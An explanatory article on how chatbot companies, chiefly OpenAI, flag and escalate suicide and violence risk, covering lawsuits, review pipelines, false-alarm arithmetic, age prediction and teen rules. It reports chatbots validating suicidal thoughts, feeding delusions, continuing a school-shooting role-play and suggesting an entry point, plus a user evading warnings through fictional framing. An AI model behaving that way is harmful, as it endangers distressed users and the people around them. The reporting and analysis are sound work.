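# When chatbot companies alert parents or police about suicide and violence risk

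## The lawsuits and policy changes of 2025

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, for schoolwork and programming, and also to talk about things they may have told nobody else, including thoughts of suicide or of hurting someone. Since 2025, chatbot companies have begun to act on such conversations outside the chat. This is called escalation, which means passing concern about a user from the chatbot to a person. A member of the company's staff first reads the conversation and decides what to do. The company may then alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, a contact whom an adult user chose in advance, or the police.

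OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that most enforcement, including bans for violence, happens "directly between OpenAI and the user", and that the company contacts others only in "some sensitive cases".

### What chatbots did before

Before these changes, ChatGPT referred suicidal users to a helpline. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, describes this approach. From early 2023, the company trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help. The models referred users in the United States to 988, the suicide and crisis line, those in Britain to the Samaritans, and those elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. OpenAI had no feature for telling a parent or a friend, and it did not report self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT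 interactions".

This left users to decide who was told. It also relied on the model to keep directing them to help, but OpenAI conceded in the same post that parts of the model's safety training could degrade over a long exchange. A chatbot that named a hotline at the first mention of suicide might, many messages later, give an answer that its rules forbid. This presumably matters most for people who return to the subject for weeks.

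Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) cited a mother who wrote in the New York Times that August that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help with a suicide note. Axios noted that the chatbot did not encourage the daughter to die, but it also did not report that she was in danger.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first of the lawsuits in federal court in October 2024. She sued Character Technologies over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had ties to the startup.

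Garcia accused the company of designing and marketing predatory chatbots to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Her lawyers also stressed that Character.AI had few if any means of notifying an adult about how often her son used the app or what he said there, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), a small outlet's account of the filings. This second complaint is more relevant to escalation, but it goes well beyond crisis alerts, because a parent who received this information would be supervising all of the child's chats.

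Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go forward, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge also rejected the free-speech argument, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish what caused the boy's death.

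The parties then settled. On 7 January 2026 the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies had also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

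### Raine v. OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. This summary of the complaint comes from Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, which advertises for clients on the same page.

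The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system scored Adam's messages for self-harm content and repeatedly flagged them, but that the company did nothing in response.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described risk factors that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he got past its warnings by saying his questions were about a fictional character.

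OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, since its terms of service forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account, but both could be true. A chatbot can name a crisis line a hundred times and make matters worse at other moments, and OpenAI conceded in its August post that this can happen in long conversations. If the count is accurate, OpenAI's chatbot followed the old routine more than a hundred times without the company telling anyone in Adam's life. OpenAI also claims in its filing that Adam told the chatbot he had reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him. This is the company's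 reading of sealed evidence, but it raises the fair point that an alert helps only if the person who gets it responds.

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate Raine with the other California suits against OpenAI, so that one judge can handle their shared legal questions and exchange of evidence. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) gives the number of cases as 12, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives it as 13. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take over.

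### The Connecticut murder-suicide

In the week of the Raine filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. He and his mother, 83-year-old Suzanne Adams, died on 5 August 2025.

The estates of Adams and Soelberg have each sued. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built a world of conspiracies around it. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Emily Lyons sued in federal court for Soelberg's estate about three weeks later. She alleges that the chatbot persuaded him his mother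 was trying to kill him, and that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o. In the rulings reported so far, no court has made findings on these allegations.

In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause its case because the state case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. He also wrote that what OpenAI knew or should have known about each risk might differ. The federal case therefore continues, while the coordination order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the bank's suit alongside Raine.

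OpenAI's policy at the time made a similar distinction. The company said in an August 2025 post that it might tell the police about a user who threatened others, but would not report one who threatened only himself. According to the estates, one man's delusions put two people in danger, and it is not obvious whether his conversations would have been classed as a threat to others while he was still having them.

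### What the suits ask for

The lawyers in these three cases largely argue product liability, with claims such as wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. None of the cases rests mainly on a duty to alert somebody. "Failure to warn" here means failing to tell customers that the product is dangerous, not failing to call a parent whose child is in trouble. A company that lost on these claims could respond by changing the model and never alert anyone. The argument that OpenAI should have called the police became central only later, in suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

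Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the eight complaints and finds that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, with failures to discourage suicide and violence among the examples. The attorneys general also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to learn which users were children. It is hard to address both the safety and privacy charges, because finding out who is a child, or who is in danger, usually means examining more of what people write.

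### OpenAI's responses by date

The litigation explains when OpenAI acted better than it explains what the company chose to do. The August post appeared on the day the Raines sued, and OpenAI wrote there that it had meant to wait for its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had changed its mind. The main steps were these:

- 26 August 2025: OpenAI discloses that staff review conversations in which users plan to harm others and that it may refer such users to the police.
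- 2 September 2025: OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promises parental controls within a month and says that sensitive conversations will go to a different kind of model.
- 16 September 2025: Altman announces a system to predict users' ages and separate rules for teenagers.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI presents parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager and receive alerts.
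- August 2026: OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens.

The first entry disclosed an existing practice in the middle of a long post about empathy and crisis lines. Users who had assumed that nobody read their chats learned otherwise from that post.

### Altman's ranking of safety, freedom and privacy

Altman published his reasoning on the day Megan Garcia testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Garcia (2025) complained that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". To alert parents, companies would have to use the same sort of information about children that she objected to them holding.

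In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) says that OpenAI's principles conflict. On privacy, he argues that people talk to chatbots as they might to a doctor or a lawyer, and that the law should protect those conversations to the same degree. He allows exceptions. Automated systems will monitor for serious misuse, and staff may review the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others. On freedom, he says adults may use the tools as they like within very broad bounds. In his hardest example, suicide, the model should not explain how to do it by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies that way.

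Altman sets different priorities for teenagers, writing, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens." The rules for them are much stricter. ChatGPT will not discuss suicide with a minor, even for a piece of fiction, which would block the approach that OpenAI later said Adam Raine had used. If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to reach the parents. If it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

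Altman never states the order of priority for adults. In his examples, freedom and privacy come first until someone else is at risk, but "threats to someone's life" could include a threat to one's own, and the post does not make clear whether staff would read an adult's suicidal messages. Some adults may also come under the rules for teenagers, because the system will apply the under-18 version when it is unsure of a user's age. In some places OpenAI may ask for an identity document. Altman acknowledges that this is "a privacy compromise for adults" but thinks it is worth making.

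Some critics doubt that safety and privacy conflict as starkly as he says. J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, credits OpenAI with unusual candour but argues that setting the two against each other can lead people to overlook designs that serve both, such as estimating age on the user's own device. J used to lead youth policy at Meta and now sells advice on youth safety, so she has an interest in such designs existing. Her objection is still a good one for age checks. It is weaker for alerts, because a parent can't learn that a child is suicidal without learning something the child may have wanted to keep private.

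Users stand to lose confidentiality and autonomy. Confidentiality is the assurance that no one else, including company staff, will see what a person writes to a chatbot unless that person agrees. Autonomy is a person's control over their own affairs, including what they talk about, whether they seek help, and who finds out. Altman's "privacy" and "freedom" are similar, but his examples of freedom concern what the model will write on request, while autonomy also covers what happens after the user sends a message.

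A safety measure can take away a user's confidentiality, their choice, or both. When ChatGPT refuses to help a 16-year-old with a short story about suicide, the writer loses a choice, but no person has read anything. When a reviewer reads a flagged chat and closes it without acting, the user loses confidentiality and may never know. A police report that the user did not agree to takes away both. Alerting a contact the user chose in advance is harder to classify. The user agreed to the alert, but perhaps months earlier and in a calmer state, and may not want it sent on the night it goes out.

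## How a conversation is flagged and reviewed

Before OpenAI contacts anyone about a user, its software must flag the user's conversation and its staff must review it. OpenAI describes this process most fully in its community safety post of 28 April 2026. The post is mainly about violence against other people, but OpenAI also uses software and human review before alerting a parent that a teenager is in distress.

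### Automated detection

OpenAI's tools examine both what users write and how they behave on the service. The company names several kinds:

- Classifiers are models that sort text into categories, such as threats of violence, usually by giving each message a score.
- Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer, so they can take more account of context.
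- Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known illegal files.
- Blocklists are lists of banned items, such as particular words or web addresses.

Hash-matching and blocklists can only find things that somebody has already listed, so they work well against copies of known child abuse images but are little use against a threat a user has just typed. Classifiers and reasoning models presumably produce most of the flags for suicide and violence. OpenAI does not give their error rates in the post, or say how high a score has to be before a conversation goes to a reviewer.

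OpenAI also acts on reports from users and other outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times investigation, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Adam Raine's family says OpenAI ignored flags on his messages. The lack of such searches may help explain why, since software can score messages for self-harm even if nobody has the job of reading the results.

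### What reviewers see and decide

Once the tools flag a conversation or an account, trained staff assess it. OpenAI says they consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The company limits their access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems and follow confidentiality rules. It does not say how far back they can read or whether they see the user's name.

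It is also unclear whether a person reviews every flagged conversation. In the April post, OpenAI implies that staff assess all of them, but on the May page it says only that its team "may review" them.

The reviewer can dismiss the case or give it a low priority. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI bans the account. If the conversation contains signs of serious real-world harm, the reviewer passes it on for a deeper investigation, a step OpenAI reserves for a small share of cases. Investigators rate the overall level of risk using "structured criteria". OpenAI has not published these criteria, but they are presumably a fixed set of questions. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

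OpenAI may then alert a parent or an adult's chosen contact, or report the user to the police. It reports a user to the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, and says it made more than 200 such reports in the third quarter of 2026. A user reported to the police may also lose their account.

OpenAI also pays people to read conversations to improve ChatGPT's style. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that hundreds of contractors read excerpts from real chats and rate possible answers. The contractors do not see usernames, and a filter first removes names, addresses and phone numbers, though OpenAI admits it can miss some identifying details. Safety review can't be anonymous in the same way, because somebody has to connect the conversation to an account before the company can ban the user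 or alert a parent.

404 Media also found chats in which users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. The chatbot cannot guarantee this, since contractors improving its style or reviewers looking for danger may read the chats.

### Bans and appeals

When OpenAI bans a user, it may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This takes away a tool the user might have used to plan an attack, but it also means OpenAI can no longer see what the person is thinking about, unless they come back under another name.

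Users can appeal to OpenAI by email or through its support service. OpenAI says that it "may" tell a user what it has done and why, that it "may reassess" the decision, and that it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. Its list of enforcement actions includes warnings and account restrictions, but not alerts to parents or reports to the police. OpenAI can restore a banned account after an appeal, but by then parents or police would already have any information it had sent them.

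OpenAI plans to automate some of the earlier steps. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats this way, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. This would let the company act without waiting for a reviewer, but users flagged by mistake would lose access just as quickly.

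Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not define the warning signs or say how many accounts it had banned or paused. The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the second half of 2026. For now, outsiders know the order of the steps but not how many conversations reach each one.

### How many users show signs of suicide risk

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two figures measure different things, because the message figure also includes hints and thoughts without a plan.

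Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that the first estimate came to about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. By September 2026 it had about 1.2 billion, so the same percentage would give 1.8 million people, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the percentage has changed.

Many people with serious thoughts of suicide would be using a popular chatbot anyway, so these numbers do not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had such thoughts in 2024.

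The estimates are also hard to check. OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on figures for something so rare. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a copy of an April investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, reports that even OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers did not know how the company had reached a related figure, for users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. One member told the newspaper that "a couple of things" were "opaque".

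The 1.2 million figure comes from OpenAI's estimate of how common these conversations are, not from a count of conversations its staff had read. The company did not say how many went to a reviewer.

### Why most flags for rare events are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if the thing it detects is rare. In a footnote, OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

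The useful measure here is the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of flagged users who really pose the risk. OpenAI calls it precision. It depends on three numbers:

- *p* is the share of all users who pose the risk.
- *s* is the share of those users whom the classifier catches, which OpenAI calls recall.
- *f* is the share of everybody else whom the classifier flags by mistake.

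The formula is:

**PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))**

The top of the fraction is the number of true flags, and the bottom is the number of all flags, true and false. When *p* is tiny, false flags outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny.

In this example of screening for planned attacks, **all the inputs are invented** except the number of users, which matches ChatGPT's weekly total. Suppose 120 of 1.2 billion users are going to attack someone. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. A human reviewer then reads every flagged conversation and confirms the flag for 80% of the true cases and 0.1% of the false ones.

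| Stage | Real attackers | Other users | Share who are real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | about 1.2 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the classifier | 108 | about 120,000 | 0.09% |
| After the reviewer | about 86 | about 120 | 42% |

The classifier is right about 99.99% of harmless users, but it still flags more than 1,100 of them for every real attacker it catches. If it wrongly flagged a tenth as many, there would still be 12,000 false flags for 108 true ones. Human review reduces the false flags much further, to about 120 people, but the two stages together miss 34 attackers.

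OpenAI could catch more of the attackers by flagging conversations with lower scores, but this would also flag more harmless people. The company accepts this trade-off in its footnote, saying it has to "tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

The example assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make mistakes independently, so a harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to mislead the reviewer. This is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that get flagged will tend to be the ones that look most like real threats, including to a person. If the reviewer kept 1% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 1,200 harmless people would remain and the PPV would fall from 42% to about 7%.

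The example also doesn't show how well OpenAI's system works, because the company has not published the real rates. The example leaves out attackers who never mention their plans to ChatGPT. It also divides people into attackers and non-attackers, although some people who are thinking about violence have not decided whether to act.

Suicide poses a different problem because the warning signs are much more common. Suppose the same invented classifier looked for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that these were still 0.15% of 1.2 billion people. It would correctly flag about 1.6 million users and wrongly flag about 120,000, for a PPV of 93%. That figure only measures how often the classifier was right about what people had written. Presumably only a small share of the 1.6 million would attempt suicide soon, so a company that wanted to alert somebody only in those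 cases would again be looking for something rare.

### The backlog of flagged cases

People also have to read the flagged conversations. If the 120,000 flags in the attack example arrived in one week and each took ten minutes to read (also an invented figure), the company would need about 500 full-time reviewers to keep up. A company with fewer reviewers has to raise the threshold for flagging, decide which flags to read first, or let a backlog build.

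In autumn 2026, The Observer reported a former OpenAI investigator's account of a backlog that lasted for months. In one case, staff read a teenager's conversation only after the date he had named. The size of the team is disputed, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had too few staff or used them badly. OpenAI's own descriptions of the process don't include waiting times.

A delay like this can make an accurate flag useless. In the attack example, the reviewer's 86 correct decisions would protect people only if they came before the attacks. False alarms can therefore harm potential victims as well as the people wrongly flagged, because harmless conversations in the queue delay the review of dangerous ones.

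### Fiction, anger and jokes

Reviewers have to work out what a person means from only what the user typed and what the chatbot wrote back. Unlike a therapist, they can't ask a follow-up question, listen to the person's tone or see them again next week. "I'm going to kill my brother" might be a threat, an exaggerated complaint or a line of dialogue from a story.

Fiction is especially difficult because people can use it as a cover, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. A company would miss people like him if it believed everyone who claimed to be writing fiction, and would investigate many novelists if it ignored such claims.

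OpenAI's staff have disagreed about such cases. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting where employees from several departments reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report to the police. In one case, OpenAI had reported a Tennessee high-school student who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

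Employees also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who came home from school and asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school, pictures of himself holding a gun, and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and suggested where he should enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police. As far as the employees knew, he had not gone on to hurt anyone.

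The Texas teenager's case is only weak evidence that the leaders were right about him. He called it a fantasy, but he was also collecting the sort of material a person would need for a real attack, and outsiders don't know how close he came to carrying one out. A correct report can be just as hard to recognise afterwards, because if the police step in and no attack follows, the case may look the same as a false alarm. This makes it difficult for OpenAI to measure its own positive predictive value (PPV), even with access to all of the conversations.

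The company also argued that reporting too many people does harm, particularly when police turn up unannounced at a young person's home. That harm is easier to justify when the person has a gun and a map of the school than when they have only written a disturbing story.

Software can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as role-play. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user who became more and more delusional. He told The Observer for its April investigation that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, often classed disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether they were, according to the Pulitzer Center's copy of the article. He tested how chatbots reply, not how companies flag users, but a classifier trained to ignore fiction could fail in the same way.

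Expert reviewers would still disagree sometimes. OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in serious mental distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were not judging how much danger the user was in, so these figures are not an error rate for human review. But reviewers probably would not agree much more often about what a stranger intends to do.

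### Risk that builds over many chats

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that some requests may raise concern only when combined with what came before. A user might write about hating his classmates in one conversation and, a week later, ask about the layout of a school. Someone reading only the second conversation would have no reason to worry.

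Delusions can develop just as gradually. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues have described a common pattern in which people start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot and then move on to personal or philosophical subjects, where it keeps agreeing with them. A tool that looks for explicit threats could miss this pattern until very late.

OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for the purpose writes the notes, and ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. The company says that it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It presents them as a way to improve the chatbot's answers and does not say whether reviewers can also read them.

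In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a wrong note could make an innocent question in a later conversation look sinister. The average also doesn't show how serious individual errors were.

Notes like these could reduce both false alarms and missed cases, since context can show that a user is writing a novel or has been joking all along. But to supply that context, OpenAI has to keep a record of what people said in their worst moments, and users who start a new chat may well assume that nothing carries over from the old one.

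## Age prediction and safer responses within the chat

OpenAI can respond to a risky conversation without alerting anyone the user knows. ChatGPT can refuse a request, answer more carefully or end the chat. Its rules are stricter for users under 18, so OpenAI now estimates the age of users who have not verified their age.

### How OpenAI estimates age

In age prediction, a model uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling it out on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow within weeks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals: how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about, which is the most intrusive signal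 because it comes from the conversations themselves.

OpenAI's age prediction can override the date of birth a user gives. A 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old may still get ChatGPT for Teens, the version for under-18s that OpenAI began to roll out worldwide on 18 August 2026. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it gives them the teenage version.

Age predictions can also change. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking new signals (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT may therefore start treating an adult who has used the ordinary version for years as a teenager. OpenAI emails them and shows a prompt to verify their age.

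### Proving that you are an adult

Persona, an outside company, handles verification. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If it asks for a document, it checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

This keeps passports and selfies from OpenAI, but the user has to trust a second company with them. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticises OpenAI for calling the process "fast" and "simple" without using plain terms such as "biometrics" or "facial recognition".

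Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Someone who dislikes having a model analyze their habits can avoid it by showing their face or passport to Persona. But a teenager who later uses an adult's verified account would presumably face no further check.

In January, OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the teenage version would "always" have a simple way to leave it. According to its help page, however, adults the system has moved out of the ordinary version can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

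### Adults restricted and teenagers missed

OpenAI gives no error rates in its launch post or on the help page, where it says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The system can mistake an adult for a teenager or a teenager for an adult, and reducing one error usually increases the other.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 (these numbers are invented). A model identifies 90 of the teenagers and wrongly restricts 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. The company then lowers the threshold for treating a user as a minor so that it misses fewer teenagers. The model now identifies 97 teenagers but wrongly restricts 15% of the adults, or 135 people. The lower threshold protects seven more teenagers and restricts 90 more adults.

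An adult mistaken for a minor loses some freedom over what to write and read, and may have to give up some privacy to get it back. A teenager the system misses gets the adult rules, including help with fiction about suicide. The default makes sense if verification is easy and most adults don't mind it. It is harder to defend when an adult has no suitable document or doesn't want to send a selfie to a company they have never heard of.

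OpenAI will also find it easier to learn about adults it mistakes for teenagers than about teenagers it mistakes for adults. The adults get an email when they are restricted and have a reason to complain. The teenagers get no notice and may be quite happy with the result, so verification requests alone would underrepresent that error.

### The rules for under-18s

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. Curry (2025) reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that the company added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, around the release of GPT-5.2. The table compares the two sets of rules, using rules OpenAI has announced since September 2025.

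| Request | Adults | Under-18s |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for suicide | Refuse by default | Refuse |
| A story in which a character dies by suicide | Help | Refuse |
| Flirtatious or romantic talk | Allow if the user asks | Refuse |
| Practical information about weapons | Refuse help with violence | Restrict even without signs of violent intent |
| Reconstruction of a past mass attack | Refuse | Refuse |

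The rule on fiction comes from Altman's 2025 ban on discussing suicide with teenagers. OpenAI's January list of restricted material also includes depictions of self-harm. The rule disadvantages teenagers who really are writing a story, or who find it easier to describe a character's despair than their own.

OpenAI does not seem to intend a ban on discussing suicide to shut out the teenagers who most need a reply, though it would if taken literally. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI commits to encouraging "real-world support in times of need", so the model should presumably withhold the harmful material and still respond to the person.

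Some of the newer rules concern the user's relationship with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers who spend a long time in the app also get more frequent reminders to take a break. These rules address the kind of dependence that the Raines allege in their suit.

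### Switching to a reasoning model

OpenAI has also used routing, which sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user was talking to. In a post on 2 September 2025, it announced that signs of acute distress would trigger a switch to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI expected reasoning models to do better because, in its tests, they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to trick.

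Later that month, adult users noticed that another model was answering some of the messages they sent to GPT-4o. They complained that OpenAI was changing models without their consent, sometimes in response to messages that were emotional but not dangerous. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

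That answer did not really address the complaint, because users who have to ask which model is replying have not agreed to the change, and many would not know to ask. OpenAI could have announced each switch in the chat or let adults choose a setting in advance. Still, routing reduces a user's confidentiality far less than human review does, because no person has to read a message for the system to switch models.

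It is unclear whether ChatGPT still works this way. OpenAI's January, July and August 2026 posts about protections for teenagers don't mention switching models, and it has trained newer default models to handle distress better, which would make switching less necessary. But those posts don't cover everything OpenAI does for adults, so the switching may well continue.

### The October 2026 limits on violence

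On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several restrictions on violent content and said it would start introducing them over the following weeks. The broadest applies to all users. When they ask about a past mass attack or its perpetrator, ChatGPT will hold back some details, including some that are available on other websites, Constantin reports. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got the weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did.

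OpenAI wants to avoid adding to an attacker's notoriety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so OpenAI does not have to work out who is dangerous. That avoids much of the false-alarm problem, but it also withholds the details from historians, journalists and novelists, and a determined attacker can look them up elsewhere. The case for the rule is stronger if a chatbot can make the details more useful than old news reports do, by gathering and comparing them. That seems plausible, but OpenAI has not shown it.

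For teenagers, ChatGPT will also restrict practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. A 16-year-old who hunts with her family may get less help than an adult asking the same thing. She can still ask how to calm a violent situation or find support.

The automatic chat endings and temporary suspensions for users who seem fixated on violence depend on detection. They seem aimed at conversations like the Texas teenager's role-play of a school shooting. OpenAI is also working on a notice to parents when it suspends a linked teenager's account.

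Ending such a chat stops the model from helping the user rehearse an attack. It could also cut off someone who was angry and might have calmed down, or who was writing about violence they had suffered. OpenAI has not published results for any of the October measures, so it is not yet known how often either happens.

### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI's best-known figures on safer answers are a year old. They come from the October 2025 post that estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI reported that clinicians had rated 630 answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. In a separate automated test, 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. The company also claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations, where it had earlier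 admitted that its safeguards could weaken.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the test conversations, decided what counted as a good answer and published the result. The 52% is also a relative reduction, so it could describe a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to about 2%, which would have very different consequences for users.

OpenAI has since started including tests for under-18s in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The tests cover subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and violence.

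### Telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager

Independent researchers have tested much newer models. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 clinicians to write 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, then expanded them into 983 versions. In some versions, the teenager accepts the chatbot's offer of help, and in others they decline it or argue with a refusal. A language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Another model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria.

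In about half the conversations, the researchers added an instruction, based on OpenAI's under-18 principles, saying that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. Comparing these conversations with the rest gives a rough idea of what a teenager might lose when age prediction mistakes them for an adult.

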